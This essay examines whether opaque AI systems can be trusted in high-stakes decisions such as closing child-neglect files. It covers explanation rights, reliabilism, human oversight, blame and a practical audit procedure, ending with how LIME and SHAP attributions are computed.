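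This falls well short of requiring interpretable models. The Court accepted that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by rerunning a neural network with altered inputs, even if nobody understands the network. Rudin thinks such what-if explanations are generally inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help anyone combine the output with facts from outside the database. But Rudin also worried that EU law might accept explanations that don't match how the model works, and the words "actually applied" address at least part of that worry.

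CK's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so its reach depends on when a score counts as a decision, which the Court addressed in its earlier SCHUFA ruling. Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the right to an explanation still applies if a human signs off on it. The article covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that they harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

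The article's original start date was 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy association IAPP. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendments keep the general start date but set later dates for some obligations and categories of system, so the right may take longer to matter in practice.

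Some philosophers doubt that these laws rest on a moral right. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that goals such as fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on seeing how the algorithm works. Their argument fits CK, who would have learned little from a page of weights. It fits the caseworker less well, because a good argument for closing the file wouldn't tell her whether the software had any information about the grandmother.

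### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard in demanding more transparency from AI than from people. Human decisions depend on hunches, first impressions and biases that people often don't know they have, and the reasons they give afterwards may be invented. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers showed people photographs of two faces, asked them to pick the more attractive one, and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

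Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation, but they think it should cover the kind of reasons people give one another, not the system's internal workings. They fear that a stricter standard could keep opaque systems out of the fields where those systems would do the most good.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the objection in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that AI should be more transparent. The usual reply disputes only the second. A supervisor can ask the caseworker why she closed the file, point out a gap in her answer and hold her to that answer next week. If she says that missed meals alone never justify a visit and then visits a family over missed meals, she has to explain the inconsistency. Giving reasons can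 also change what people do. In follow-ups to the face experiments, people who had justified the switched photograph tended to choose that face when asked again. Although their reasons did not explain their original choice, they became a fair guide to their later ones. A post-hoc explanation of a model's output does not constrain the model's later outputs in this way.

The reply is good, but it doesn't prove enough to support Rudin's conclusion. The office can answer some questions about the software better than the caseworker can answer them about herself. It can rerun a file without the missed meals and see whether the recommendation changes, but she can't forget about them and decide afresh. The office could also hold her and her managers accountable for relying on an opaque system, because accountability requires someone to answer for the decision, and someone can do that even if the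 model isn't readable.

Asking more of software than of people does little harm if a four-line list predicts as well as a secret score, and Zerilli and colleagues themselves regard transparency as desirable. The double-standard objection is stronger where the readable model makes more mistakes. A hospital that rejected a better program for reading scans because nobody could explain how it worked would expose its patients to more errors. Alex John London's defence of opaque systems starts from medicine, where doctors often rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

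## The view that a proven record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades although nobody can fully explain why it helps. They rely on these drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs work. London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge opaque AI in much the same way. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of such systems, treats this comparison as the best objection to its position.

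London also thinks plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because the accepted theory implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were developing more cancer and dying more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and most of them presumably began with a plausible explanation of why they should work.

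When knowledge of causes is this patchy, London would give tested accuracy more weight than explanation. If a readable program misses 8% of tumours and an opaque one misses 5%, a hospital that chooses the readable program will miss 300 more of every 10,000 tumours. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even when they are less accurate, and that designers should take this into account. This is a fair practical point, because a program can't help patients if doctors ignore it, but it doesn't show that doctors are right to ignore the more accurate program.

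A well-known pneumonia case is harder to settle. A neural network that predicted deaths from the disease ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have denied it to the asthma patients it was saving. Caruana and colleagues, who reported the problem, preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma.

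London argues instead that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake was using it to predict who would die without that care. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, agree, and think that proper documentation of the data could have exposed the mismatch. They seem right about the mistake, but a test on past patients would have counted the asthma predictions as correct, so a good record could have hidden the danger. London proposes approving systems only for specific tasks, as regulators do with drugs, and comparing them with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes.

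### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Formanek's theory of *computational reliabilism* explains why a record could justify someone in believing an output. It borrows from process reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. The argument has three steps:

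1. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it.
2. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give correct outputs most of the time.
3. People can recognise a reliable algorithm from indicators outside it, without tracing how it reached the output.

The word "tends" matters in the second step because software that has handled twenty easy files without a mistake may still do badly on the next twenty. Durán therefore looks for indicators that the software would also do well on other cases, and sorts them into three types.

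*Technical performance* includes error rates, data handling, and validation, which compares outputs with actual outcomes. It also includes the history of similar methods, because programmers learn from failures. For example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing missed critical bugs. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from hurting someone.

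*Scientific practice* concerns whether the system's concepts and assumptions fit what experts know. Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained on about 1,850 ID photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that, given one photograph from each group, it would tell which was which about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But nothing in the system reflected how laws, policing or poverty affect who gets convicted. Durán concludes that its accuracy was not grounds for believing that a particular person was a criminal.

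Durán uses *social construction of reliability* to mean the process in which other people test, debate and replicate a system's results, then accept or reject the system. In medicine this includes clinical trials. For the caseworker's office, the test on 1,000 old files would be an indicator of technical performance. Social workers could check whether the software's definition of "neglect" resembles theirs, and an outside team could repeat the test in another county.

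The second type of indicator is in tension with London's argument. Software that recommended removing as much breast tissue as possible would once have fitted expert knowledge very well, while software that recommended lithium would have had little theory to support it. Still, experts can use their knowledge to catch errors that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study that used machine learning to identify cancers from traces of microbes. Many of the microbes had never appeared in research on human disease, and some came from extreme environments where no human lives. Another team later invalidated the results, partly because some of the supposedly microbial DNA was mislabelled human DNA.

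Durán admits that the theory has no rule for ranking the indicators or for handling conflicts between them. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this openness, and say that developers could add more indicators, such as estimates of a system's uncertainty. But the office can't use the theory to decide whether to rely on its software if the software passes the accuracy test and the social workers think its concept of neglect is nonsense.

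Humphreys also argues that a few terrible errors can undermine a system that is nearly always right. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a patient, Kathryn, whom the program NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error returns, it is probably systematic, and investigators should look for the indicator that was missing or wrong. In Kathryn's case, nobody had checked whether the program could tell one patient's drugs from another's. This is a sensible way to repair a system, but it is less good at protecting people. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so almost any error would return, and Kathryn had to be flagged before anyone knew what to check.

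Even a reliable output doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, say that justified belief in a result is "necessary but not sufficient" for a physician to be justified in acting on it. A program might reliably predict that chemotherapy would give a patient three more months, but she might not want to spend them in hospital. If 19 in 20 recommendations to close a file are right, a caseworker may be justified in believing that a child doesn't need a visit. She could still decide to visit because a 1 in 20 chance of leaving a hungry child without help is too high.

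### Which cases the record covers

The caseworker must decide about one child, using a record that covers a large group of files. Suppose the software is right on 90% of all files, 95% of school reports and 70% of files about families new to the county. The seven-year-old's file is a school report about a family that has just arrived, so all three figures seem to apply. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference-class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

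She could use the narrowest group, school reports about new families. But if the office has only six of those and the software got five right, she has learned very little. If she also matches on the child's age and the missed meals, she may find no earlier files.

In medicine, too, valid methods can give one patient very different risk estimates, because they use different risk factors and so place the patient in different groups (Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

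Opacity makes it harder to choose the group of cases on which to measure reliability. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) describes an image-recognition system that identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough, for example. The system is reliable on ordinary photographs but unreliable across the full range of pictures someone could give it, so Buijsman proposes measuring reliability on inputs similar to the actual one. This seems right, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Changing a single pixel can sometimes change an image system's answer. The caseworker's software might therefore treat two files that look alike to her very differently, and she doesn't know which differences affect its output.

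Ratti and Zuchowski develop the comparison with drugs in their reply. A drug's record comes with a dose, a condition and a description of the patients it suits, and a doctor uses these to judge whether the drug will help the next patient. Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to likewise publish where the data came from, who should use the system, what it is for and how well it performs for each subgroup. They also separate reliability in the original setting from reliability in a new one, a distinction they think computational reliabilism lacks.

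This would help the caseworker, but AI systems may work less reliably in new settings than drugs do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that a model's performance can fall sharply even in another hospital in the same city. Older software has failed in this way too. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation module that had worked on Ariane 4, and it destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity had produced a number too large for the module to store. Doctors can also watch how a patient responds to lithium and stop the drug if it does harm. The caseworker often lacks this safeguard, because she may never hear about a child again after closing the file.

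*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose a method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. If such a method gives some members of one of these groups a 10% risk, about 10% of those members have the outcome. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) accepts that nobody can measure one person's probability but notes that data on a large enough group can prove a model wrong.

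This seems the most useful reply, because it lets the office decide in advance which groups the software must do well on, instead of looking for the child's one true risk. The office can't include every group, though, because unless a system predicts perfectly, each person will belong to some groups for which its scores are wrong on average. So when the office chooses the groups, it is partly deciding for whom errors matter most.

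### When the user disagrees with a reliable system

Suppose the software recommends closing the file, but the caseworker thinks she should visit. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, discusses this as the reconciliation problem, the question of how people should adjust their judgment when they disagree with a system whose reasoning they can't see.

Computational reliabilism suggests following whichever of the two is more reliable. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear which one that is. A system might beat doctors across the whole population and do worse than them in one community or on one disease. (An update can also change the comparison.)

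Simple arithmetic shows how far overall accuracy can help. If the only options are to close the file or visit, exactly one side is right in every disagreement. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the disagreements. Let *p* be the software's accuracy, *q* the caseworker's accuracy without its help, and *d* the share of files on which they disagree. Then

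share of disagreements in which the software is right = ½ + (p − q) ÷ 2d

In the office's test, p was 0.90, q was 0.85 and d was 0.19, so the software was right in about 63% of disagreements. That is much less impressive than 90%, because the 90% includes files that the caseworker would also have got right.

Even if nobody has counted the disagreements, the two accuracy figures limit the answer:

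| Software's accuracy | Caseworker's accuracy | Disagreements in which the software is right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 91% to 100% |
| 90% | 85% | 60% to 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 0% to 33% |

If the caseworker knows that the software is 90% accurate, she still needs to know how accurate she is on the same kind of file before she can decide whether to follow it. If the software is right 99% of the time and she is right 90% of the time, she should usually follow it, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. As AI systems improve, more decisions may look like this, which would weaken Hatherley's objection.

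But the caseworker may know something that changes the odds. Suppose that in the office's test she had first-hand news about the family, such as the grandmother moving out, in 10 of the 120 disagreements that the software got right and 30 of the 70 that she got right. She was then right in 30 of the 40 disagreements where she had such news. In cases like these she should follow her own judgment, even though the software is more accurate overall and is usually right when they disagree.

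She doesn't need to see the software's reasons to learn this. The office could record why caseworkers depart from recommendations and later check how often each kind of departure was right. Computer scientists have a similar method for two models that disagree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes Reconcile, a procedure by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein. It collects the cases in which the models' predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, which *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) writes as

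{x : |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| > ε}

Here f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two models' predictions for case x, and ε is the chosen amount. The procedure splits these cases by which model gave the higher prediction, compares each model's average prediction with the actual outcomes, and corrects the model where the error matters most. Each correction makes that model more accurate, and the procedure repeats until the two models rarely disagree by much.

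An office can't correct a caseworker's judgment so neatly, but it can count the same kind of cases. Counting works poorly for rare facts. If no earlier file involved a grandmother who moved out, the caseworker has to guess how much her move matters and whether the software already had that information.

When a person and a system disagree over more than two options, the more accurate of them is still right more often, but both may be wrong. Suppose that when a doctor and a system give different diagnoses, the system is right 40% of the time, the doctor 25% and neither 35%. Following the system is better than following the doctor, but ordering another test could be better than either.

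Astronomers build pictures of black holes from sparse radio data that fit many different images, and they can't travel there to see which is right. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can still establish that an opaque method is reliable without opening it up, but should trust it only where other methods can check its results. Similarly, the caseworker could check the program's result by ringing the nurse. A second program trained on the same county records would be a weaker check, since it might repeat the first one's mistakes.

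### Reasons for the people affected

A family might accept that the software is accurate but still object that nobody has told them why the office made its decision. *“Just” accuracy?* makes this objection to London, arguing that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources.

According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a key cause of disputes about ending treatment is that doctors don't make clear what they expect to happen or why they want to stop. They may think the treatment can't help, or they may need the bed for someone else. For a hospital that wants to make fewer mistakes, a program's opacity may be acceptable if it predicts survival better than doctors do. But a family can't tell from a more accurate prediction whether the hospital is rationing beds.

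The hospital can explain this even if it can't see how the model works, because rationing is its own policy. It can tell the family what the program predicted, how often such predictions have been right, and why the hospital stops treatment below a certain chance of survival. Ferrario and colleagues would add the record of how the doctor and the program have performed together, which they think can help patients and others judge whether to accept the result.

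But none of this shows whether the program got the facts about this patient right. The seven-year-old's mother can't learn from a 95% success rate on other people's files whether another family's missed appointment affected the recommendation in her case. The comparison with drugs also helps less here, because she can't opt out of the office's decision the way a patient who isn't satisfied with lithium's record can usually refuse to take it.

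## Who should do the checking: the person deciding or the institution

Somebody has to decide when to follow the software, however good its record is. The caseworker could decide this herself, one file at a time. Or the office could decide in advance, by testing the software and telling staff which outputs to act on, which to treat as advice and which to ignore.

### The case for a final human decision

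The World Medical Association's official policy assigns the checking to the person deciding. Its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a "physician in the loop", a licensed physician who reviews every AI output before it affects a patient's care and keeps final authority over it. The statement also says patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible.

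One reason to want a person involved is that a caseworker may know that a grandmother has moved out, while the software has only what somebody recorded. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, connects this to a principle of individual justice, which holds that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A model trained on old files generalises from them, so Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. Caseworkers learn from earlier families too, so the contrast is not absolute, but a caseworker can notice that a family differs from all the others she has met and change her mind because of it. The same freedom lets two caseworkers treat identical families differently.

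Better data could weaken the argument from context, since a future system might know about the grandmother. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) offer an argument that would hold however much the software improved. They think it matters whether those who judge others could be judged in the same way themselves. A judge could one day be a defendant, and a caseworker with children could be investigated for neglect, but software could never be in either position. They conclude that people should keep making some kinds of judgments themselves, even if machines become better at them in every practical sense.

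They also think mercy can't be automated. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) similarly defends a strong role for mercy and equity in court. Equity here means correcting a general rule when it gives the wrong result in a case its makers didn't foresee. A judge might give a lighter sentence to a thief who spent the year before trial nursing a dying parent, although no guideline mentions this.

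*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* makes a preliminary attempt to include mercy in algorithmic sentencing, and distinguishes mercy as a form of justice from pure mercy. The first kind seems easier to program, because a court that owes leniency to one seriously ill defendant presumably owes it to others. Pure mercy is harder to program because nobody is entitled to it.

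These arguments apply more strongly in some settings than in others, since mercy matters a great deal in sentencing but hardly at all in reading a chest scan. The arguments also depend on a person actually judging the case, which a rule requiring "a human decision" may not ensure. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) notes that European law had embraced such a right and American law was moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

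The definition matters in recruitment because a person can make every decision but use judgment in only some of them. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate gets a low automated score and a manager rejects them with a click.

### Learning a system the way a handler learns a dog

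Many people who want human oversight think it depends on explanations. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025), 77% of a panel of experts disagreed that effective oversight reduces the need for explainability, and some warned that reviewers without explanations would end up rubber-stamping the system's output. If they are right, nobody can properly oversee an opaque system, so requiring a human to make the final decision also means requiring a model that people can understand.

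Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks familiarity can do much of what explanations were supposed to do. Wood compares the user to the handler of a combat dog, who can't see why the dog does what it does but, after months of working with it, can often tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood also points out that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals act as they do.

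Wood is mainly concerned with war, and wants soldiers to work with an AI system from its training onwards. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, see how retraining corrects them, and try to trick or break it. Buying a finished system without this preparation would be like buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. In the field, the system's handler would judge whether using it there was lawful and safe, and call off a strike if it wasn't. Afterwards the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

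Experience testing a system can reveal things that its accuracy figure doesn't show. A targeting system might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without taking account of nearby civilians. A soldier who had tested it on a crowded street would know this, and would also know that a less lethal system might be more trustworthy for peacekeeping.

The caseworker could do something similar in a week. She could write invented reports and change one detail at a time, such as the missed meals, the surname, or how long the family has lived in the county. If the recommendation stays the same whatever she types in the notes box, the software probably doesn't use her notes, and she needs to weigh information such as news about a grandmother herself. This kind of test seems the most useful part of Wood's proposal, and it would be useful even if the comparison between AI systems and dogs were wrong.

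The "gut feelings" that Wood hopes handlers will develop are more doubtful. Wood concedes that familiarity can produce trust without making someone better at prediction, and that handlers need some technical knowledge. They also need feedback. A dog handler sees at once when the dog attacks the wrong person, but the caseworker rarely learns whether she was right to close a file. An update could also change the system overnight, so that her experience with the old version no longer applies.

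Wood also notes that, unlike a dog, one AI system can run on many machines, so a single flaw can spread much further. Another problem is that soldiers can get attached to machines that armies use partly to keep them out of danger. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Wood suggests pairing soldiers with the program and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that they can sacrifice the vehicle without losing their partner. Wood describes the whole proposal as a sketch, and nobody has shown that handlers make better decisions than ordinary users.

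Under this model, the handler is responsible for what the system does. That seems fair if she helped to train it, knows where it fails and can refuse to use it. But the caseworker received her software from a vendor and has eleven more files to read, and she would still be responsible for the decision.

### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in her position can be blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person nearest the failure protects the technology's reputation.

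Elish's early example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save money.

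In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the plane into a stall. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish finds part of the explanation in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though decades of research suggest that people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover goes wrong, it therefore counts as the pilot's failure. Similarly, if a vendor sells office software on the condition that a caseworker reviews every recommendation, each wrongly closed file counts as a failure of review.

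On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447, three years after a lower court acquitted them, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports, and the presiding judge criticised the lower court for ignoring the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Airbus said it would appeal. A court can therefore shift blame from the people operating a system back to an institution, but here that took 17 years and led to a fine of €225,000 for each company.

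The operator isn't always blamed first. When the Therac-25 gave patients radiation overdoses, the press blamed the machine. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to take the blame for a system's failure straight after a well-publicised disaster. The death of a child whose file an office had closed would be such a disaster, and reporters would probably learn the caseworker's name before anyone had examined the software.

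Operators can still be at fault. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the software had misidentified her and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off. The safety driver may also have been looking at her phone. Elish argues that an inquiry that examines only the driver leaves out the people who disabled the automatic braking and gave her a monitoring job that humans do badly.

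The argument does weaken a simple version of the final-decision view, because having the last word makes someone fairly answerable only if she also has the information, time and authority to use it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that AI can multiply the number of military targets and cut the time for considering each to minutes or seconds, so it is unclear how much control the person approving them has. The World Medical Association's position seems divided. It says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but also that developers, hospitals and physicians should share liability according to their roles. These claims are compatible only if "final" responsibility doesn't mean most of the blame.

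### Making the institution prove its case

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad tool. If critics object that a risk score is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that the score is only advice and that a trained official will always make the decision. This reassures people who believe the official will catch the score's mistakes, but Green thinks the evidence suggests that officials generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The tool then goes into use with its faults uncorrected, and the agency and vendor can blame the official when something goes wrong.

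Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision, and if it plans to rely on human oversight, it must produce evidence that the oversight works. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the tool without approval.

The child-protection office would have to show how often its caseworkers catch mistakes, and could no longer just say that they check every recommendation. If most of them catch as few as the caseworker who caught only 14 of the 70 mistakes she could have, the office can't count their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, find a use for the software that is safe without the review, or not buy the software.

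Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the U.S. states building rules for AI in government. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that such rules may treat a human's presence as if it were human judgment. Like Green, Spatola wants evidence about the people as well as the software, including tests of whether staff can still detect the software's failures after using it for a long time.

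Proof takes time, though, and delay also harms people. In the office's test, the software made 100 mistakes and the caseworker made 150. If the software would do as well on new files, the office could make avoidable mistakes during a year of hearings. Green's approach seems right for a decision as serious as closing a neglect report, but it would be excessive for software that sorts the office's post.

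Institutions also make mistakes. A manager who has spent the year's budget on the software has a reason to find that it works, which is why the public stage matters. An institution's bad rule also does more damage than one caseworker's bad habit, because it affects every file in the county. The office needs to hear from the people who use its rules, or it may repeat a mistake for years.

### What happens to hard cases

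A more basic objection is that rules set in advance take away discretion in the cases that need it most, such as this grandmother's, which nobody could have known about when writing the office's rules last spring.

Green proposes assessing separately how much discretion a decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. Policies that rely on oversight tend to treat these as one question, as if adding a person with discretion could make up for a poor algorithm. When a decision needs a great deal of judgment, a person should make it, but that doesn't justify showing her an unreliable score. If the score is reliable, she can use it as advice, provided there is evidence that she uses it well.

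An office can also write discretion into its rules. For instance, it could tell staff to follow their own judgment whenever they have first-hand news about a family, since the caseworker was usually right in such disagreements. This protects her more than a general permission to disagree, because if the decision turns out badly, she will have followed a policy the office had tested and her manager had signed.

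Some hard cases will fit no category, so she also needs a general right to depart from the rule. This keeps most of what Binns and Tasioulas want, since she can still respond to what nobody foresaw. It doesn't fully satisfy Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who would object to letting software decide certain matters even if the office had proved that it decides them better. Their objection seems strong for criminal sentencing but weak for the order in which a caseworker reads her files.

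### A procedure for the office

The office would start by listing the decisions the software could affect and what a mistake in each would cost. Total accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose the software's 100 mistakes were 40 wrong closures and 60 needless visits, while the caseworker's 150 were 25 wrong closures and 125 needless visits. If one wrong closure is as bad as *w* needless visits, the harm from each is

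software = 40w + 60

caseworker = 25w + 125

The software does less harm only if *w* is below about 4.3. If the office thinks that leaving a child without help is ten times as bad as a needless visit, it should prefer the caseworker alone to the software alone, even though she makes 50% more mistakes. Accuracy tests can't determine *w*, so managers would have to choose it, and Green's public review would let families argue about the choice.

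Next, the software would run on new reports for a few months without showing caseworkers its recommendations. The office would compare the software's recommendations and the caseworkers' decisions with what it later learned about the children. Old files can make software look better than it is, because staff have had time to fill in gaps and correct surnames. The World Medical Association likewise wants validation under real conditions before hospitals adopt a system widely. Hiding the recommendations creates a problem if the software flags a child whose file a caseworker has just closed, so a separate team could review the most alarming disagreements after the caseworker has decided.

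With these results, the office could decide what to do with each type of output:

| Output | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Visit", on a school report | Automatic: the visit goes into the diary | The caseworker can discover a mistake when she gets there |
| "Close", on a school report | Advice: a caseworker decides | A mistake may never come to light |
| Either, on an anonymous phone call | None: staff don't see it | The caseworker was right in 60 of 80 disagreements |

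An office that worried more about intruding on families would move the first row to "advice", and the law might require this in some places. But each row gives a reason people can dispute, which is better than showing staff every output and telling them to be careful.

Once the software is in use, the office needs to know what people would have decided without it. On a random tenth of the files marked "advice", the caseworker could record her own judgment before the recommendation appears. Green discusses having people judge first as a way to improve oversight, but the risk of anchoring makes a sample safer than a rule for every file. The sample would also let the office calculate *a* and *s* from real work.

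When the software is good, its real mistakes may be too rare to show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The office could test them by mixing in old files whose correct answers it knows, with wrong recommendations attached. It would have to withdraw each planted file before anyone acted on it. Airport security services test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

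The office would also record every override and the reason for it, as the ICO recommends. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to screen reports of child neglect, overrides need written reasons and a supervisor's approval, according to Green. These requirements discourage careless overrides and produce useful evidence, but they also make agreeing easier than overriding, especially for someone with many files left. The office could offset this by asking for a short reason on a random sample of the recommendations that staff accept. Reviewers also need manageable caseloads, which the ICO lists among its expectations, or they will probably copy the same reasons from one file to the next.

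When the vendor updates the software, the permissions in the table should lapse until the new version passes the same tests. The purchase contract would have to require the vendor to announce updates and let the office keep using the old version until then. The office would keep checking even if the software stayed the same, because families and reporting habits change. The World Medical Association warns that a system's performance can drift over time even within the same group of patients.

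Finally, the office should decide before launch what would make it stop using the software automatically. It might do so after a certain number of serious mistakes in one audit, or if results for newly arrived families fell below an agreed level. The ICO recommends setting target accuracy rates and tolerances, and suggests returning to manual review when automated decisions fall below them. If the office waits until there is a problem, it may already have cut the staff it would need to work without the software, and managers will be tempted to make excuses for the poor results.

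An institution can stop using an AI system only if its staff can still do the job without it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, and the World Medical Association wants hospitals to keep clinicians in practice for when an AI system is unavailable or unreliable. The caseworker's office could switch the software off for one day each month and give her fewer files that day.

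## Whether explanations help people spot wrong outputs

When using the software, the caseworker still has to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Vendors often offer to help by putting an explanation next to each one. If the software were a short list of rules, the rules would be the explanation. A neural network needs a post-hoc explanation from a separate method or from the model itself, which the caseworker would probably see as a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

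### Where the bar chart comes from

The bars are feature attributions, numbers showing how much each piece of data raised or lowered the score. The most common methods calculate them by changing the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes, so they don't require access to the model's inner workings.

One popular method, LIME, can explain a score based on text. Suppose the software scores the nurse's report. LIME makes many copies of the report with different words deleted, gets a score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

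score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

Each z stands for one word and is 1 if a copy keeps that word and 0 if it doesn't. Copies closer to the original get more weight. If the b for "hungry" is large, copies that kept it tended to get higher scores, so the screen highlights the word.

Another popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the caseworker's file contains two facts, and the software predicts these risks of neglect depending on which of them it has:

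| Facts the software has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Missed meals | 45% |
| No earlier reports | 17% |
| Both | 20% |

Missed meals raise the risk by 15 points if SHAP adds them first, but by only 3 points if it adds them second. The average is 9, so the chart shows a bar of +9. The absence of earlier reports lowers the risk by 13 points or 25 points, so its bar is −19. Together the bars account for the fall from 30% to 20%. In general,

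bar for a fact = average, over every order of adding the facts, of (score after adding it − score before)

With several hundred facts there are far too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the average. They also have to replace each missing fact, often with a value from another family's file. This can create families that couldn't exist, such as one in which an only child has an older brother in care.

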